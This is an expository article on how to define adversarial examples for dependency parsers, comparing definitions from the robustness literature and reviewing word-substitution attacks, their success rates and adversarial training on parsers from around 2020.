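# Defining adversarial examples for dependency parsers: perturbation bounds and changed trees

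## Dependency trees and the classification definition of an adversarial example

A dependency parser takes a sentence and returns its grammatical structure as a tree of links between words. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The term comes from image recognition, where the alteration is a faint change to the pixels and the mistake is a wrong label. In 2020 researchers began applying the idea to parsers, mostly by replacing a few words in a sentence and checking whether the parser produced a wrong tree.

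A wrong output is harder to define for a parser than for an image classifier. A picture of a cat with faint noise added is still a picture of a cat, so the correct label is clear. Changing a word in a sentence, however, may change its correct dependency tree. Definitions of an adversarial example that are equivalent for images can therefore differ for parsers.

### Heads, dependents and scores

Dependency grammar describes a sentence by links between pairs of words. The French linguist Lucien Tesnière wrote in 1959 that the mind perceives connections between a word and its neighbours (cited in Jurafsky and Martin's draft textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). In "She ate pasta", the verb "ate" is the head of two dependents, "She" and "pasta". An arc runs from the head to each dependent, with a label that names the relation, here subject for "She" and object for "pasta".

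To be a tree, a set of arcs must meet two constraints, which Gómez-Rodríguez and Alemany-Puig (2026) give in *Formal Constraints on Dependency Syntax*: every word has exactly one head, except a single root, which has none, and no path along the arcs leads back to its starting point. Many parsers add a dummy root at position 0 so that the real root also has a head. These parsers need a further rule, that only one arc may leave the dummy. *Please Mind the Root* (2020) showed that parsers sometimes broke this rule. On 63 treebanks (collections of sentences with trees drawn by human annotators), a strong parser of the time returned a tree with several roots for 1.80 percent of sentences on average, and for 24 percent in Kurmanji, where the training set held 20 sentences.

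F is the parser under attack, also called the victim parser, and F(x) is the tree it returns for the sentence x. T(x) is the correct tree for x, as a trained annotator would draw it. If x is in a treebank, the human-annotated tree stored with it is called the gold tree, y, and parsing researchers assume that y equals T(x).

Researchers usually score parsers word by word. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words to which the parser gives the correct head. The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share for which both the head and the label are correct. The convention on the community page *dependency parsing* is to leave out punctuation marks. In "She ate pasta with cheese", "cheese" depends on "pasta". A parser that attaches "cheese" to "ate" instead, and makes no other mistake, gets four of the five heads right. Its UAS is 80 percent, but the tree as a whole is wrong.

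A change in a parser's output can affect whole-tree scores much more than word scores. *Please Mind the Root* reports that forcing its parser to obey the single-root rule changed UAS by 0.0083 percent in relative terms, while the share of sentences with an entirely correct tree changed by 0.60 percent. The paper calls attachment scores "forgiving" for that reason. Competition rules can be harsher. Under the rules in Universal Dependencies' *Evaluation*, the scoring page for a 2018 parsing competition, a cycle or a second root anywhere set the score for that test file to zero, whereas an unknown label deducted a single point.

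### How a graph-based parser arrives at a tree

Many of the parsers that researchers have attacked are graph-based. Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models*, describe such a parser as a maximisation. Write Y(x) for the set of all valid trees over the words of x, and A(ŷ) for the arcs of a candidate tree ŷ. Then

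The parser F assigns a sentence x the highest-scoring tree in Y(x), the set of candidate dependency trees for x, so F(x) = argmax over ŷ ∈ Y(x) of s(x, ŷ). A tree's score is the sum of its arc scores, s(x, ŷ) = Σ s(h, m), taken over the arcs (h, m) ∈ A(ŷ), where h is the head and m is its modifier.

The parser scores every possible arc from a head h to a dependent m and returns the tree whose arcs have the highest total score. Researchers call this arc-factored scoring because a tree's score is a sum with one term per arc.

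A parser searches over whole trees because picking the best head for each word separately may produce a cycle. Suppose that for "Dogs bark" the arc from "bark" to "Dogs" scores 10, the arc from "Dogs" to "bark" scores 8, and the arcs from the dummy root to "bark" and to "Dogs" score 5 and 1. The best head for "Dogs" is then "bark", and the best head for "bark" is "Dogs", which forms a cycle rather than a tree. There are two valid trees. The one with "bark" as the root scores 5 + 10 = 15, and the one with "Dogs" as the root scores 1 + 8 = 9, so the parser returns the first. For longer sentences, an algorithm finds the best tree without listing them all, in a number of steps that grows with the square of the sentence length.

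In the toy example, an attack could change both heads by changing only one arc score. If an edit to the input raised the 8 to 15 and left the other scores alone, the wrong tree would win by 16 to 15. A neural parser computes arc scores from the whole sentence, so replacing one word can shift the score of any arc, including arcs between words that the attacker did not change.

Other parsers build the tree step by step instead of scoring arcs and searching. The definitions below apply to both kinds of parser because they require only that F maps each sentence to one tree.

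### A label set that depends on the input

An image classifier assigns each image a label from a fixed set, such as ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. A parser's set of possible outputs depends on the length of the sentence and grows very fast as sentences get longer.

A sentence of n words has n^(n−1) possible dependency trees. Cayley's formula gives n^(n−2) ways to join n numbered points into an undirected tree. Each of these yields exactly n dependency trees, as *Memory limitations are hidden in grammar* (2019) explains, because any of the n words can be the root, with all arcs pointing away from it. With three words, there are three choices of root, and the other two words can both attach to it or form a chain below it in either order, which makes nine trees. For n = 10, the count is 1,000,000,000, as listed in *Number of labeled rooted trees with n nodes* in the On-Line Encyclopedia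 of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

The number of possible trees depends on which structures are allowed. A three-word sentence has nine possible trees if only one word may attach to the dummy root, and 16 if several may. Some parsers return only projective trees, in which every word under an arc descends from the head of that arc. Seven of the nine trees are projective. These totals ignore arc labels. With k possible labels for each of the n − 1 arcs between words, each of the nine trees has k^(n−1) labelled versions.

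A digit classifier can be wrong about an image in nine ways, while a parser can be wrong about the heads in a ten-word sentence in 999,999,999 ways. Some of these wrong trees differ from the correct tree by a single arc, and others share almost no arcs with it. Defining an adversarial example by a change in output is therefore not very informative for parsers unless the definition also specifies how much change counts.

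Since a tree is a set of arcs between numbered positions, replacing a word leaves Y(x) unchanged, but inserting or deleting one changes it. A tree over six words can never equal a tree over five, so if x' is one word longer than x, then F(x') ≠ T(x) even when the parser has analysed x' perfectly. Comparing the trees of two sentences therefore makes sense only if the sentences have equal length or there is a matching between their words. Attacks that replace words one for one meet this condition. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, attacked parsers with a generator that rewrites the whole sentence and may change its length, so they could not simply reuse the original tree.

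### The definition from image classification

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example". Their classifier f maps an image x, a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1, to one of k labels. Given a label l other than the one that f assigns to x, they looked for the smallest change r that produces it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

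The norm ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a numerical optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the classifier's loss for the label l. They searched for the smallest weight on size at which the label still flipped. This method worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. For one small network that recognised handwritten digits with 1.64 percent test error, an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, still left 51 percent of the images correctly classified, so the attack depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size.

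Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the problem round. They fixed the size of the change in advance and asked how much damage it could do. Their bound is ‖η‖∞ < ε: no single pixel may move by ε or more. They had a physical argument for it. A digital image often stores 8 bits per pixel and so discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, and a sensible classifier should not respond to differences that a camera would throw away. Inside such a bound they computed the change in one step, the "fast gradient sign method":

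η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the training loss, θ the parameters and y the correct label. Each pixel moves by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 a simple digit classifier went to 99.9 percent error. An allowance of a quarter of the pixel range is far above camera precision, of course, and for that case they fell back on another argument: the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people still read them without difficulty.

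The classification definition uses a norm and a bound ε. The inputs x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε form a ball around x. An untargeted attack succeeds if some x' in the ball has f(x') ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds if some x' in the ball has f(x') = l, where l is a wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Solving the minimal-change problem of Szegedy and colleagues settles the targeted case for every ε at once, since the ball of radius ε contains a success exactly when the smallest r has norm at most ε. The definition allows different norms. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) surveys attacks under L₂, L∞ and L₀. L₀ counts the changed coordinates, regardless of how much each one changed, and is the closest of the three to counting replaced words.

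The formula uses y, the label of x, in place of the correct label of x'. This works only if the ball is small enough that the correct label cannot change inside it. Szegedy and colleagues state explicitly that, in vision, tiny perturbations do not normally change what an image shows.

Sentences have no pixels, so Zheng and colleagues replaced the norm with a more general constraint. In the notation used from now on, a function σ compares x' with x and returns one or more non-negative numbers, ε holds a bound for each, and the perturbed sentence must satisfy σ(x', x) ≤ ε. One component of σ could be the share of words replaced and another the distance in meaning. The attack succeeds if F(x') ≠ y. *A Closer Look into the Robustness of Neural Dependency Parsers* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula. Both groups say that the bound is also meant to guarantee that x' has the same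 correct tree as x. This is harder to justify for sentences than it was for images in the camera argument, because the difference between two words does not disappear below some threshold of precision.

### Three definitions and when they agree

The formula F(x') ≠ y is one choice among several. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the machine-learning literature by a simple question: with what does one compare the model's answer on x'? They found three possibilities. For a parser, and always with σ(x', x) ≤ ε, an attack succeeds

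- under the **prediction-change definition** if F(x') ≠ F(x), whether or not either tree is correct;
- under the **corrupted-instance definition** if F(x') ≠ T(x), the correct tree of the original sentence;
- under the **error-region definition** if F(x') ≠ T(x'), the correct tree of the perturbed sentence.

The name "corrupted instance" comes from the idea that the model receives a damaged copy of x and has to recover the right answer for the original. The "error region" is the set of inputs on which the model is wrong, and the attacker tries to push x into it. Zheng and colleagues' formula is the corrupted-instance definition, since y stands for T(x).

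Diochnos and colleagues also name two conditions under which the differences disappear. *Initial correctness* means that the model is right about the original, so F(x) = T(x). *Truth proximity* means that the correct answer stays the same under all allowed perturbations, so T(x') = T(x) whenever σ(x', x) ≤ ε.

The proof for parsers is short. Assume both conditions and take any x' with σ(x', x) ≤ ε. Initial correctness gives F(x) = T(x), and truth proximity gives T(x) = T(x'). So F(x), T(x) and T(x') are one and the same tree. The three definitions compare F(x') with that tree, and therefore F(x') passes or fails all of them together. ∎

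Initial correctness alone makes the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions equivalent, because it makes F(x) and T(x) the same tree. Truth proximity alone makes the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions equivalent. Without one of these conditions, the corresponding pair can disagree, as a one-word edit to "She ate pasta with cheese" shows. The correct head of "cheese" is "pasta". In this example, the parser gets every other word right, so only the head of the last word matters.

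| Head of "cheese" in F(x) | New last word | Its correct head | Its head in F(x') | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pasta (right) | chopsticks | ate | ate | success | success | failure |
| pasta (right) | chopsticks | ate | pasta | failure | failure | success |
| ate (wrong) | butter | pasta | ate | failure | success | success |
| ate (wrong) | butter | pasta | pasta | success | failure | failure |

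With "chopsticks", the correct tree changes, because one eats with chopsticks and the phrase now attaches to the verb. Under two of the definitions, the attack succeeds if the parser follows this change correctly and fails if the parser misses it. With "butter", the correct tree stays the same, but the parser was wrong from the start. If it repeats its error, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions count that existing error as a successful attack. If the new word happens to make the parser's output correct, the prediction-change definition counts the correction as a successful attack.

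With only two labels, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions always give opposite answers once the correct label changes, because F(x') must match either the old label or the new one. A sentence has many possible trees, so a parser can return one that is neither T(x) nor T(x'). The attack then succeeds under both definitions, though different words may count as errors under each.

The prediction-change and error-region definitions can give very different values for robustness, as Diochnos and colleagues showed with classifiers of bit strings. In their example, the true rule c outputs "yes" when all the bits on a certain list are 1, and the learned rule h does the same with its own list. The attacker flips bits, and robustness is the average number of flips needed for an attack to succeed. Let |h| and |c| be the lengths of the lists. Under the prediction-change definition, robustness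 is |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|), which does not depend on the true rule. Under the error-region definition, it is at most 1 + min(|h|, |c|) whenever the two rules differ. If the learned rule lists 20 bits and the true rule lists two, robustness is about ten flips under the prediction-change definition and at most three under the error-region definition.

If the learned rule is exactly right, robustness under prediction change is still about ten flips, but error-region robustness is infinite because the error region is empty. Similarly, if F equals T on every sentence, the parser has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, but under the other two it has one wherever an allowed edit changes the correct tree. It seems odd to hold that against a parser that never makes a mistake, which is partly why Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default.

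They add that defining success is separate from measuring it, and that the other definitions can still be used as approximations when the ground truth for x' is unknown. For a parser, checking for prediction change requires running the parser twice. Checking the corrupted-instance condition requires a gold tree for x, which a treebank already supplies. Checking the error-region condition requires a correct tree for every sentence the attack produces, and no treebank contains those trees.

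Work on image classification usually assumes both initial correctness and truth proximity. This is reasonable because the attacks of Szegedy and colleagues start from correctly classified images and add changes too faint to alter what the image shows. Wang and colleagues carry both assumptions over to parsing, including F(x) = y in their problem statement and requiring that the bound preserve the tree. Both assumptions are in doubt for parsing. Initial correctness now requires an entire tree to be right, and in the experiments of Han and colleagues, two strong parsers gave different trees for 34.2 percent of the unedited test sentences, so at least one parser was wrong on each of those. Truth proximity can fail after a one-word edit. Han and colleagues point out that changing "am" to "fire" in "I am a writer" gives the sentence a new correct tree.

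## First view: the perturbation must preserve the correct tree

The earliest attacks on parsers used the corrupted-instance definition, under which an attack succeeds if F(x') differs from the gold tree of the original sentence. That comparison is fair only if the edit does not change the correct tree, so this view relies mainly on the bound on the edit to prevent such changes.

### The definition and the two jobs of its bound

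Zheng and colleagues took their two conditions, F(x') ≠ y and σ(x', x) ≤ ε, from work on text classifiers. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) points out that there is no simple distance between two sentences, so it has σ return a list of numbers and makes ε a list of bounds. A changed sentence must satisfy every bound to count as an adversarial example.

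In the classifier work, σ was a pair of numbers. The first was the distance between the average word vectors of the two texts, and it had to stay below 0.2. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and similar words have vectors that are close together. The second was the change in the text's log-probability under a simple language model, and it had to stay below 2. Kuleshov and colleagues dropped the second bound for spam, because spam is often too malformed for the language model to be useful.

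Zheng and colleagues want the bound to make the edit imperceptible and thereby ensure that x' has the same correct tree as x. Wang and colleagues list being imperceptible and preserving the correct tree as separate requirements. They count an edit as imperceptible if the new sentence is fluent, and they ask human annotators whether the edit preserved the syntactic structure.

It makes sense to separate the two requirements, because a sentence can meet either one without the other. *A systematic comparison of methods for low-resource dependency parsing* (2019) made extra training data by swapping words with the same grammatical annotation, which turned "He borrowed a book from the library" into "He wore a umbrella from the library". Any reader would notice that edit, but the paper keeps the original tree for the new sentence. Conversely, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast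 Sets* (2020) describes how annotators changed where prepositions attached by editing only the noun phrases next to them.

### Why syntax replaces meaning

Attacks on text classifiers usually require x' to mean the same as x. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that preserving the meaning normally preserves the correct output. They mention one exception, the task of telling modern English from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

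Parsing is a much larger exception, because keeping a sentence's meaning is neither sufficient nor necessary for keeping its tree. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by the dog" mean the same thing but have different trees, while "The white cat slept" and "The black cat slept" differ in meaning but have the same tree. Zheng and colleagues therefore require the syntactic structure to stay the same and relax the requirement on meaning. They explicitly accept "black" for "white" and "dog" for "cat". They argue that a robust parser should do equally well on all sentences with the same syntax, whatever they are about.

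Requiring the perturbation to preserve the correct tree allows the attacker more changes than a synonym rule would. But this requirement is much harder to check automatically than whether two words are similar in meaning, because reliably establishing that two sentences have the same correct tree would take an excellent parser.

### The constraint as a list of tests

Neither group computes σ as a single distance, and most of its entries are tests that a replacement word passes or fails. Morris and colleagues write constraints on text in general this way, as a set of functions that each return yes or no. Such a test fits the formula if its entry in σ is 0 for a pass and 1 for a fail, with a bound of 0. The numerical limits fit without conversion.

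| Test | Zheng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Same tag as the old word | Same tag as the old word |
| Protected words | Pronouns, articles, conjunctions, numerals, interjections, interrogative determiners, punctuation | The same list |
| Fit with the context | Among up to 50 candidates from BERT | Perplexity rises by at most 20 |
| Word similarity | No test | Cosine similarity of at least 0.7 |
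| Grammar | No test | Grammar checker |
| Share of words changed | At most 5, 10 or 15 percent | At most 15 percent |

The part-of-speech test uses an automatic tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Zheng and colleagues protect the listed word classes because words in them have few substitutes, or because replacing them can easily break the syntax. BERT is a language model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, so its suggestions tend to fit the sentence.

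The replacement words do not always fit the sentence. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the older method changed "Most of those freed had spent at least 25 years in prison" to "Most of those freed were spent at least 25 years in prison". "Had" and "were" are both past-tense verbs and neither is on the protected list, but the new sentence is ungrammatical.

Their own method adds tests of similarity, grammar and perplexity. The similarity test compares word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms closer together, and it rejects any pair whose cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) is below 0.7. The grammar test uses an off-the-shelf checker. Perplexity measures how badly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text, so a large rise suggests the new word is out of place.

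The perplexity limit applies to each replacement separately, because Wang and colleagues define the rise for the original sentence with one word replaced. A sentence with three replacements can therefore end up more than 20 points above the original even if each replacement passes the test on its own.

The similarity test reintroduces a constraint on meaning, although Wang and colleagues use it because words that are not synonyms often make a sentence less fluent. Morris and colleagues explain that vectors of this kind also push antonyms apart, so the test would probably reject "black" for "white", which Zheng and colleagues offered as a model of a harmless edit. The test therefore excludes more sentences than preserving the tree requires. The sentences it allows are still not all paraphrases, since Morris and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.9 for words and a strict limit on whole sentences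 before human judges agreed that the meaning had survived.

Wang and colleagues also added candidates from three other sources: nearby words in the vector space, words that share a basic unit of meaning in a hand-built dictionary, and synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. BERT, as both groups used it, produces only single word pieces, so it could never propose a word like "emancipated" for "freed". BERT supplied the most candidates, 28.64 per word on average, but only 0.54 of those passed the tests, compared with 2.06 out of 20.54 from the vector space. Wang and colleagues conclude that BERT's candidates are worse, but part of the gap arises because the vector-space candidates come from the same vectors that the similarity test uses.

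A stricter test of syntax is possible with human annotation. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) replaces a word only with one that occurs elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same relations to its dependents. If only the part of speech has to match, a verb that never takes an object can replace one that does.

### One substitution through the tests

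Zheng and colleagues open with this sentence:

*The link between the futures and stock markets ripped apart.*

Replacing "stock" with "exchange" makes the parser give four words the wrong head. The substitution meets their tests as follows.

- **Part of speech.** The tagger marks both "stock" and "exchange" as singular nouns, so the pair passes.
- **Protected words.** Nouns are not on the list.
- **Fit with the context.** "Exchange markets" is a natural phrase in financial news, and the sort of thing that BERT would suggest.
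- **Share of words changed.** The sentence has 11 tokens if the full stop counts as one. One replacement is 9.1 percent, which is within the budgets of 10 and 15 percent and over the budget of 5 percent.

The substitution should pass the extra grammar test, since it replaces one singular noun with another. It is less clear whether it would pass the extra similarity test, because "stock" and "exchange" often appear together but are not synonyms, and the adjusted vectors favour synonyms. If their similarity is below 0.7, the sentence is an adversarial example under one paper's σ but not the other's, even though the parser makes the same four mistakes.

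"Exchange" modifies "markets" just as "stock" did, and no other word's head should change. The gold tree for the original sentence is therefore still correct, and the four heads that differ from it are the parser's errors.

### How the attacks search

A sentence of ordinary length has a great many allowed variants, so both groups first look for the words the parse depends on most and then replace them one at a time.

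In the black-box setting, the attacker can run the parser but cannot look inside it. Zheng and colleagues replace each word in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word, parse the result, and record how far the UAS falls. They keep as many of the positions with the largest falls as the budget allows. At each one, they try the BERT candidates with the right part of speech and choose the one that lowers UAS the most. For a sentence of 20 words and a budget of 15 percent, ranking the words takes 20 parses, and testing 50 candidates at each of three positions takes at most 150 more.

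Wang and colleagues rank words by a mixture of the two attachment scores:

I(x, xᵢ) = λ · ΔUAS + (1 − λ) · ΔLAS,

where xᵢ is the i-th word, ΔUAS and ΔLAS are the falls in score when the placeholder replaces it, and λ is 0.5. They then go down the ranking. For each word they compute the same mixture for every surviving candidate, discard candidates that do not lower the score of the current sentence, and put in the best of the rest. If a word has no useful candidate, they move on to the next one, and they stop when they have changed 15 percent of the words. The method of Zheng and colleagues fixes its positions in advance, so a position without a usable candidate wastes part of the budget. Both searches are greedy, meaning that they never go back on a replacement, and they can miss combinations that work only together.

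In the white-box setting, the attacker can also read the parser's parameters and compute gradients. Zheng and colleagues use these to measure how comfortably the correct arcs are winning. Write hₘ for the correct head of word m and s(h, m) for the parser's score for an arc from h to m. The summed margin is

M(x) = Σₘ max[ s(hₘ, m) − max over j ≠ hₘ of s(j, m), −c ],

with c ≥ 0. Each term is the score of the correct arc minus the score of its best rival. The floor at −c keeps the attack from spending effort on an arc that is already losing by a wide margin.

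The sentence "Dogs bark" from the previous section illustrates what M measures. The correct arc into "Dogs" scores 10 and its only rival scores 1, a margin of 9. The correct arc into "bark", from the dummy root, scores 5 and the rival arc from "Dogs" scores 8, a margin of −3. With c = 5, the sum is 6. The parser still returns the correct tree, because choosing the best head for both words would create a cycle. A lower M makes a mistake more likely, but no value of M guarantees that the tree will change.

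The attack then asks how M responds to each word. Let eᵢ be the vector of word i and Gᵢ the gradient of M with respect to eᵢ. A word is important if Gᵢ is long, since a small shift in its vector then has a large effect on the margins. The attack computes the point

eᵢ − α · Gᵢ / ‖Gᵢ‖₂,

which lies a distance α from the original word in the direction that lowers M fastest. Zheng and colleagues set α to 15. This resembles the gradient step in attacks on images, except that pixel values can go wherever the gradient points and a sentence has to consist of words. The attack therefore takes the allowed BERT candidate whose vector is nearest to that point. It repeats the procedure until it reaches the budget or 40 trials have passed without a fall in UAS. It also breaks off once a sentence has lost more than 30 percent in UAS, so the average scores under white-box attack do not show the most damage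 that the method could do.

### Success rates in 2020

Zheng and colleagues attacked the biaffine parser that Dozat and Manning published in 2017, a graph-based parser close to the best of its time. They trained and tested it on the English Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus with 2,416 test sentences. Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2020) released the attack code in *DPAttack*. The success rate is the share of attempted sentences in which the edit caused new errors. This condition is narrower than F(x') ≠ y, which can hold without any edit if the parser already gets the sentence wrong.

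For the version of the parser that takes only words as input, UAS on the unedited test set was 95.52 percent.

| Attack | Budget | Words changed, on average | UAS under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 5% | 0.99 | 90.91 | 42% |
| Black-box | 10% | 1.52 | 89.38 | 49% |
| Black-box | 15% | 2.23 | 88.69 | 51% |
| White-box | 5% | 0.60 | 87.80 | 55% |
| White-box | 10% | 1.50 | 83.73 | 68% |
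| White-box | 15% | 2.40 | 80.35 | 77% |

Tripling the budget adds only 9 percentage points to the black-box success rate and 22 to the white-box rate. Changing about one word is enough for most of the sentences that the black-box attack can break. Even at the highest success rate, where 77 percent of sentences contain a new error, the parser still assigns the right head to about four words in five.

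Zheng and colleagues tested two more versions of the parser. One also receives part-of-speech tags, and attacks on it succeeded less often than on the word-based version, at 44 percent black-box and 69 percent white-box with the largest budget. They suggest that the tags make the parser more robust because replacement words must keep the same tag. The other version builds its word vectors from characters. They describe the word-based version as the most vulnerable of the three, which is true under white-box attack (77 percent against 64 for the character version). Under black-box attack with the same budget, the character version was more vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 60 percent against 51 for the word-based version.

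In a separate test, they allowed changes to only one part of speech at a time. White-box attacks on the word-based parser succeeded on 87 percent of sentences when replacing prepositions, 73 percent for verbs, 65 percent for nouns, 40 percent for adverbs and 37 percent for adjectives. They did not allow preposition replacements in the main experiments, so the main results exclude the part of speech for which attacks succeeded most often.

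### Stricter tests and other parsers

Wang and colleagues repeated the black-box attack on the word-based biaffine parser with their own candidates and tests, again at 15 percent. The success rate was 44 percent, compared with 51 percent for the older attack, and UAS under attack was almost the same, at 88.95 against 88.69. The new sentences were far more natural, with an average perplexity of 139.99, close to the unedited test set's 127.67, while the older attack's sentences averaged 267.96. Annotators judged that 85 percent of the new sentences kept their structure, against 75 percent of the older ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the older attack's successes came from sentences that were ungrammatical or whose correct tree had changed.

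That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it, because the candidates, the ranking and the tests all changed together. Morris and colleagues warn that when two attacks differ in both their search and their constraints, neither can be singled out as the cause of a difference in success rate. The tests clearly matter a great deal, since the rate for Wang and colleagues' attack was 89 percent with the part-of-speech filter alone. Attacks on classifiers are similarly sensitive. When Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints of a well-known synonym attack until its output satisfied human judges, its success rate on film reviews fell from 86.6 to 10.6 percent.

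For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues switched to a more usual conversion of the treebank and counted an attack as successful whenever LAS fell, so wrong labels counted as well as wrong heads. The rates below are therefore not comparable with the 44 percent above. They attacked the biaffine parser and the stack-pointer parser, which builds its tree step by step, and tested each with four kinds of word vectors in turn. GloVe assigns every word one fixed vector. ELMo, ELECTRA and RoBERTa are pre-trained language models whose vectors depend on context.

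| Word vectors | Biaffine | Biaffine after adversarial training | Stack-pointer | Stack-pointer after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 55.3% | 38.5% | 52.6% | 36.2% |
| ELMo | 47.5% | 33.2% | 46.8% | 34.1% |
| ELECTRA | 50.6% | 33.4% | 50.3% | 34.2% |
| RoBERTa | 46.1% | 29.5% | 45.1% | 29.1% |

The choice of vectors made more difference than the choice of parser. The paper's text describes the stack-pointer parser as slightly easier to attack, but the published attack success rates for that parser are lower in all four rows. ELECTRA's result is surprising because it was as accurate as RoBERTa on unedited sentences. Wang and colleagues attribute this to ELECTRA's training, in which it learns to detect words that a program has swapped into a text. It may treat the attacker's words as swapped and produce vectors unlike any in the parser's training.

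Unfamiliar words are part of the explanation for GloVe too. In the attack on the biaffine parser with GloVe, 906 of the inserted words did not occur in the parser's training set. When Wang and colleagues removed all such words from the candidates, the success rate fell from 55.3 to 45.5 percent. They conclude that these words degrade the parser. Having fewer candidates would also lower the success rate, so the drop of about ten points is probably an upper estimate of the effect of unfamiliarity. The attack still succeeded on nearly half of the sentences using only words that the parser had seen in training.

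These rates describe parsers from 2017 and 2018 with word vectors from no later than 2020. Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025), in *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format*, report state-of-the-art accuracy in 17 languages from large language models that first tag each word and then give its head and label. We cannot infer from the older rates how often word substitutions would cause errors in such a parser.

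### Training on the attacked sentences

Adversarial training adds attacked sentences to the training data, each with the tree the parser should have produced. Zheng and colleagues generated such sentences from a random half of the training set. For the word-based parser, training on white-box examples raised UAS under white-box attack from 80.35 to 88.87 percent but lowered UAS on unedited sentences by 0.36 points. Training on black-box examples raised UAS under white-box attack to only 80.82 percent, and improved it slightly under black-box attack, from 88.69 to 90.03 percent.

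They used only half of the data because they feared that training on too many attacked sentences would reduce accuracy on normal ones. Wang and colleagues generated examples from the entire training set and found no such harm. The biaffine parser with RoBERTa went from 97.09 to 97.03 percent UAS on unedited sentences, and from 92.14 to 95.30 percent under attack. Attacks on that parser still succeeded for 29.5 percent of sentences. For most parsers, the benefit levelled off at between 50 and 70 percent of the examples.

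Wang and colleagues also tried averaging the predictions of several parsers with different word vectors, a defense that does not require knowing the attack in advance. Combining all four kinds of vectors lowered the attack's success rate against the biaffine parser from 46.1 percent with RoBERTa alone to 41.5 percent, a much smaller improvement than retraining gave.

### Scoring against human annotation

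The best argument for this view is that a person, not another program, supplied the correct tree. As long as the edit leaves that tree unchanged, a successful attack exposes a real mistake without requiring new annotation. UAS and LAS keep their usual meaning, so researchers can compare accuracy under attack with ordinary accuracy.

Han and colleagues instead judged each attack with two reference parsers. They found similar trends when they swapped the victim and reference roles, which is reassuring about the method. But the same edit can mislead both the victim and a reference parser, whereas a gold tree does not depend on any parser's output. In tests by Wang and colleagues, sentences built to attack the biaffine parser with GloVe succeeded 55.3 percent of the time against that parser and 40.3 percent of the time against the stack-pointer parser, which had not been used to build them.

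Adversarial training needs the gold tree even more directly, because a parser can only learn from x' if it is given a tree for it. Knowing that F(x') differs from F(x) does not supply that tree. Reusing y supplies one for every sentence the attack generates, but if an edit changes the correct attachment, reusing y trains the parser to get that sentence wrong.

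## Second view: the perturbed sentence has its own correct tree

Han and colleagues argue that small edits change the correct tree too often for the original gold tree to be treated as correct for x'. They use other parsers to estimate T(x'), the correct tree of the perturbed sentence, and compare F(x') with that estimate.

### From "I am a writer" to "I fire a writer"

In the usual conversion of the Penn Treebank, a linking verb such as "am" depends on the noun after it, so "writer" is the root of "I am a writer". Replacing "am" with "fire" gives "I fire a writer", whose root is "fire".

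| Word | Correct head in "I am a writer" | Correct head in "I fire a writer" |
|---|---|---|
| I | writer | fire |
| am / fire | writer | none (root) |
| a | writer | writer |
| writer | none (root) | fire |

Three of the four heads change. A parser that analyses the new sentence perfectly scores 25 percent UAS against the old gold tree, so under the corrupted-instance definition the edit counts as a very successful attack.

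Zheng and colleagues' tests would not reliably prevent this. "Am" and "fire" have the same part-of-speech tag, and verbs are not on the protected list. The 15 percent budget rules out the edit here because one word is a quarter of the sentence, but it would allow the same replacement in any sentence of seven words or more. The similarity test that Wang and colleagues added would probably reject the pair because the verbs are not synonyms.

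The example also depends on the annotation scheme. Wang and colleagues point out that Zheng and colleagues converted the treebank differently and kept the linking verb as the head when a noun or adjective follows it. Under that scheme, "am" is the head of both "I" and "writer", just as "fire" is, so all four heads stay the same and only the label on "writer" changes. The old tree could then be reused to score an attack by UAS, but not by LAS.

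### Why a gradient attack stops after one step

A white-box attack needs a correct tree to push the parser away from. Han and colleagues write P(y | x) for the probability the parser gives to the tree y for input x. Their baseline attack looks for a small shift δ in the word vectors, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that makes P(y | x + δ) as low as possible. It approximates δ with one step of the fast gradient sign method and replaces a word with the one whose vector is nearest to the shifted point.

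Another step would have to lower the probability of T(x'), but nobody has annotated x'. If the attack kept using y after "am" had become "fire", it would lower the probability of a tree that is already wrong, and it could push the parser towards the correct tree for the new sentence. Zheng and colleagues repeat their gradient step many times, which makes sense only if y remains correct, as they assume. Han and colleagues do not assume this, so their baseline takes only one step.

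An attacker could in principle substitute another parser's tree for T(x'). Han and colleagues used a different method, a generator that rewrites the whole sentence, but it also needs a substitute for T(x').

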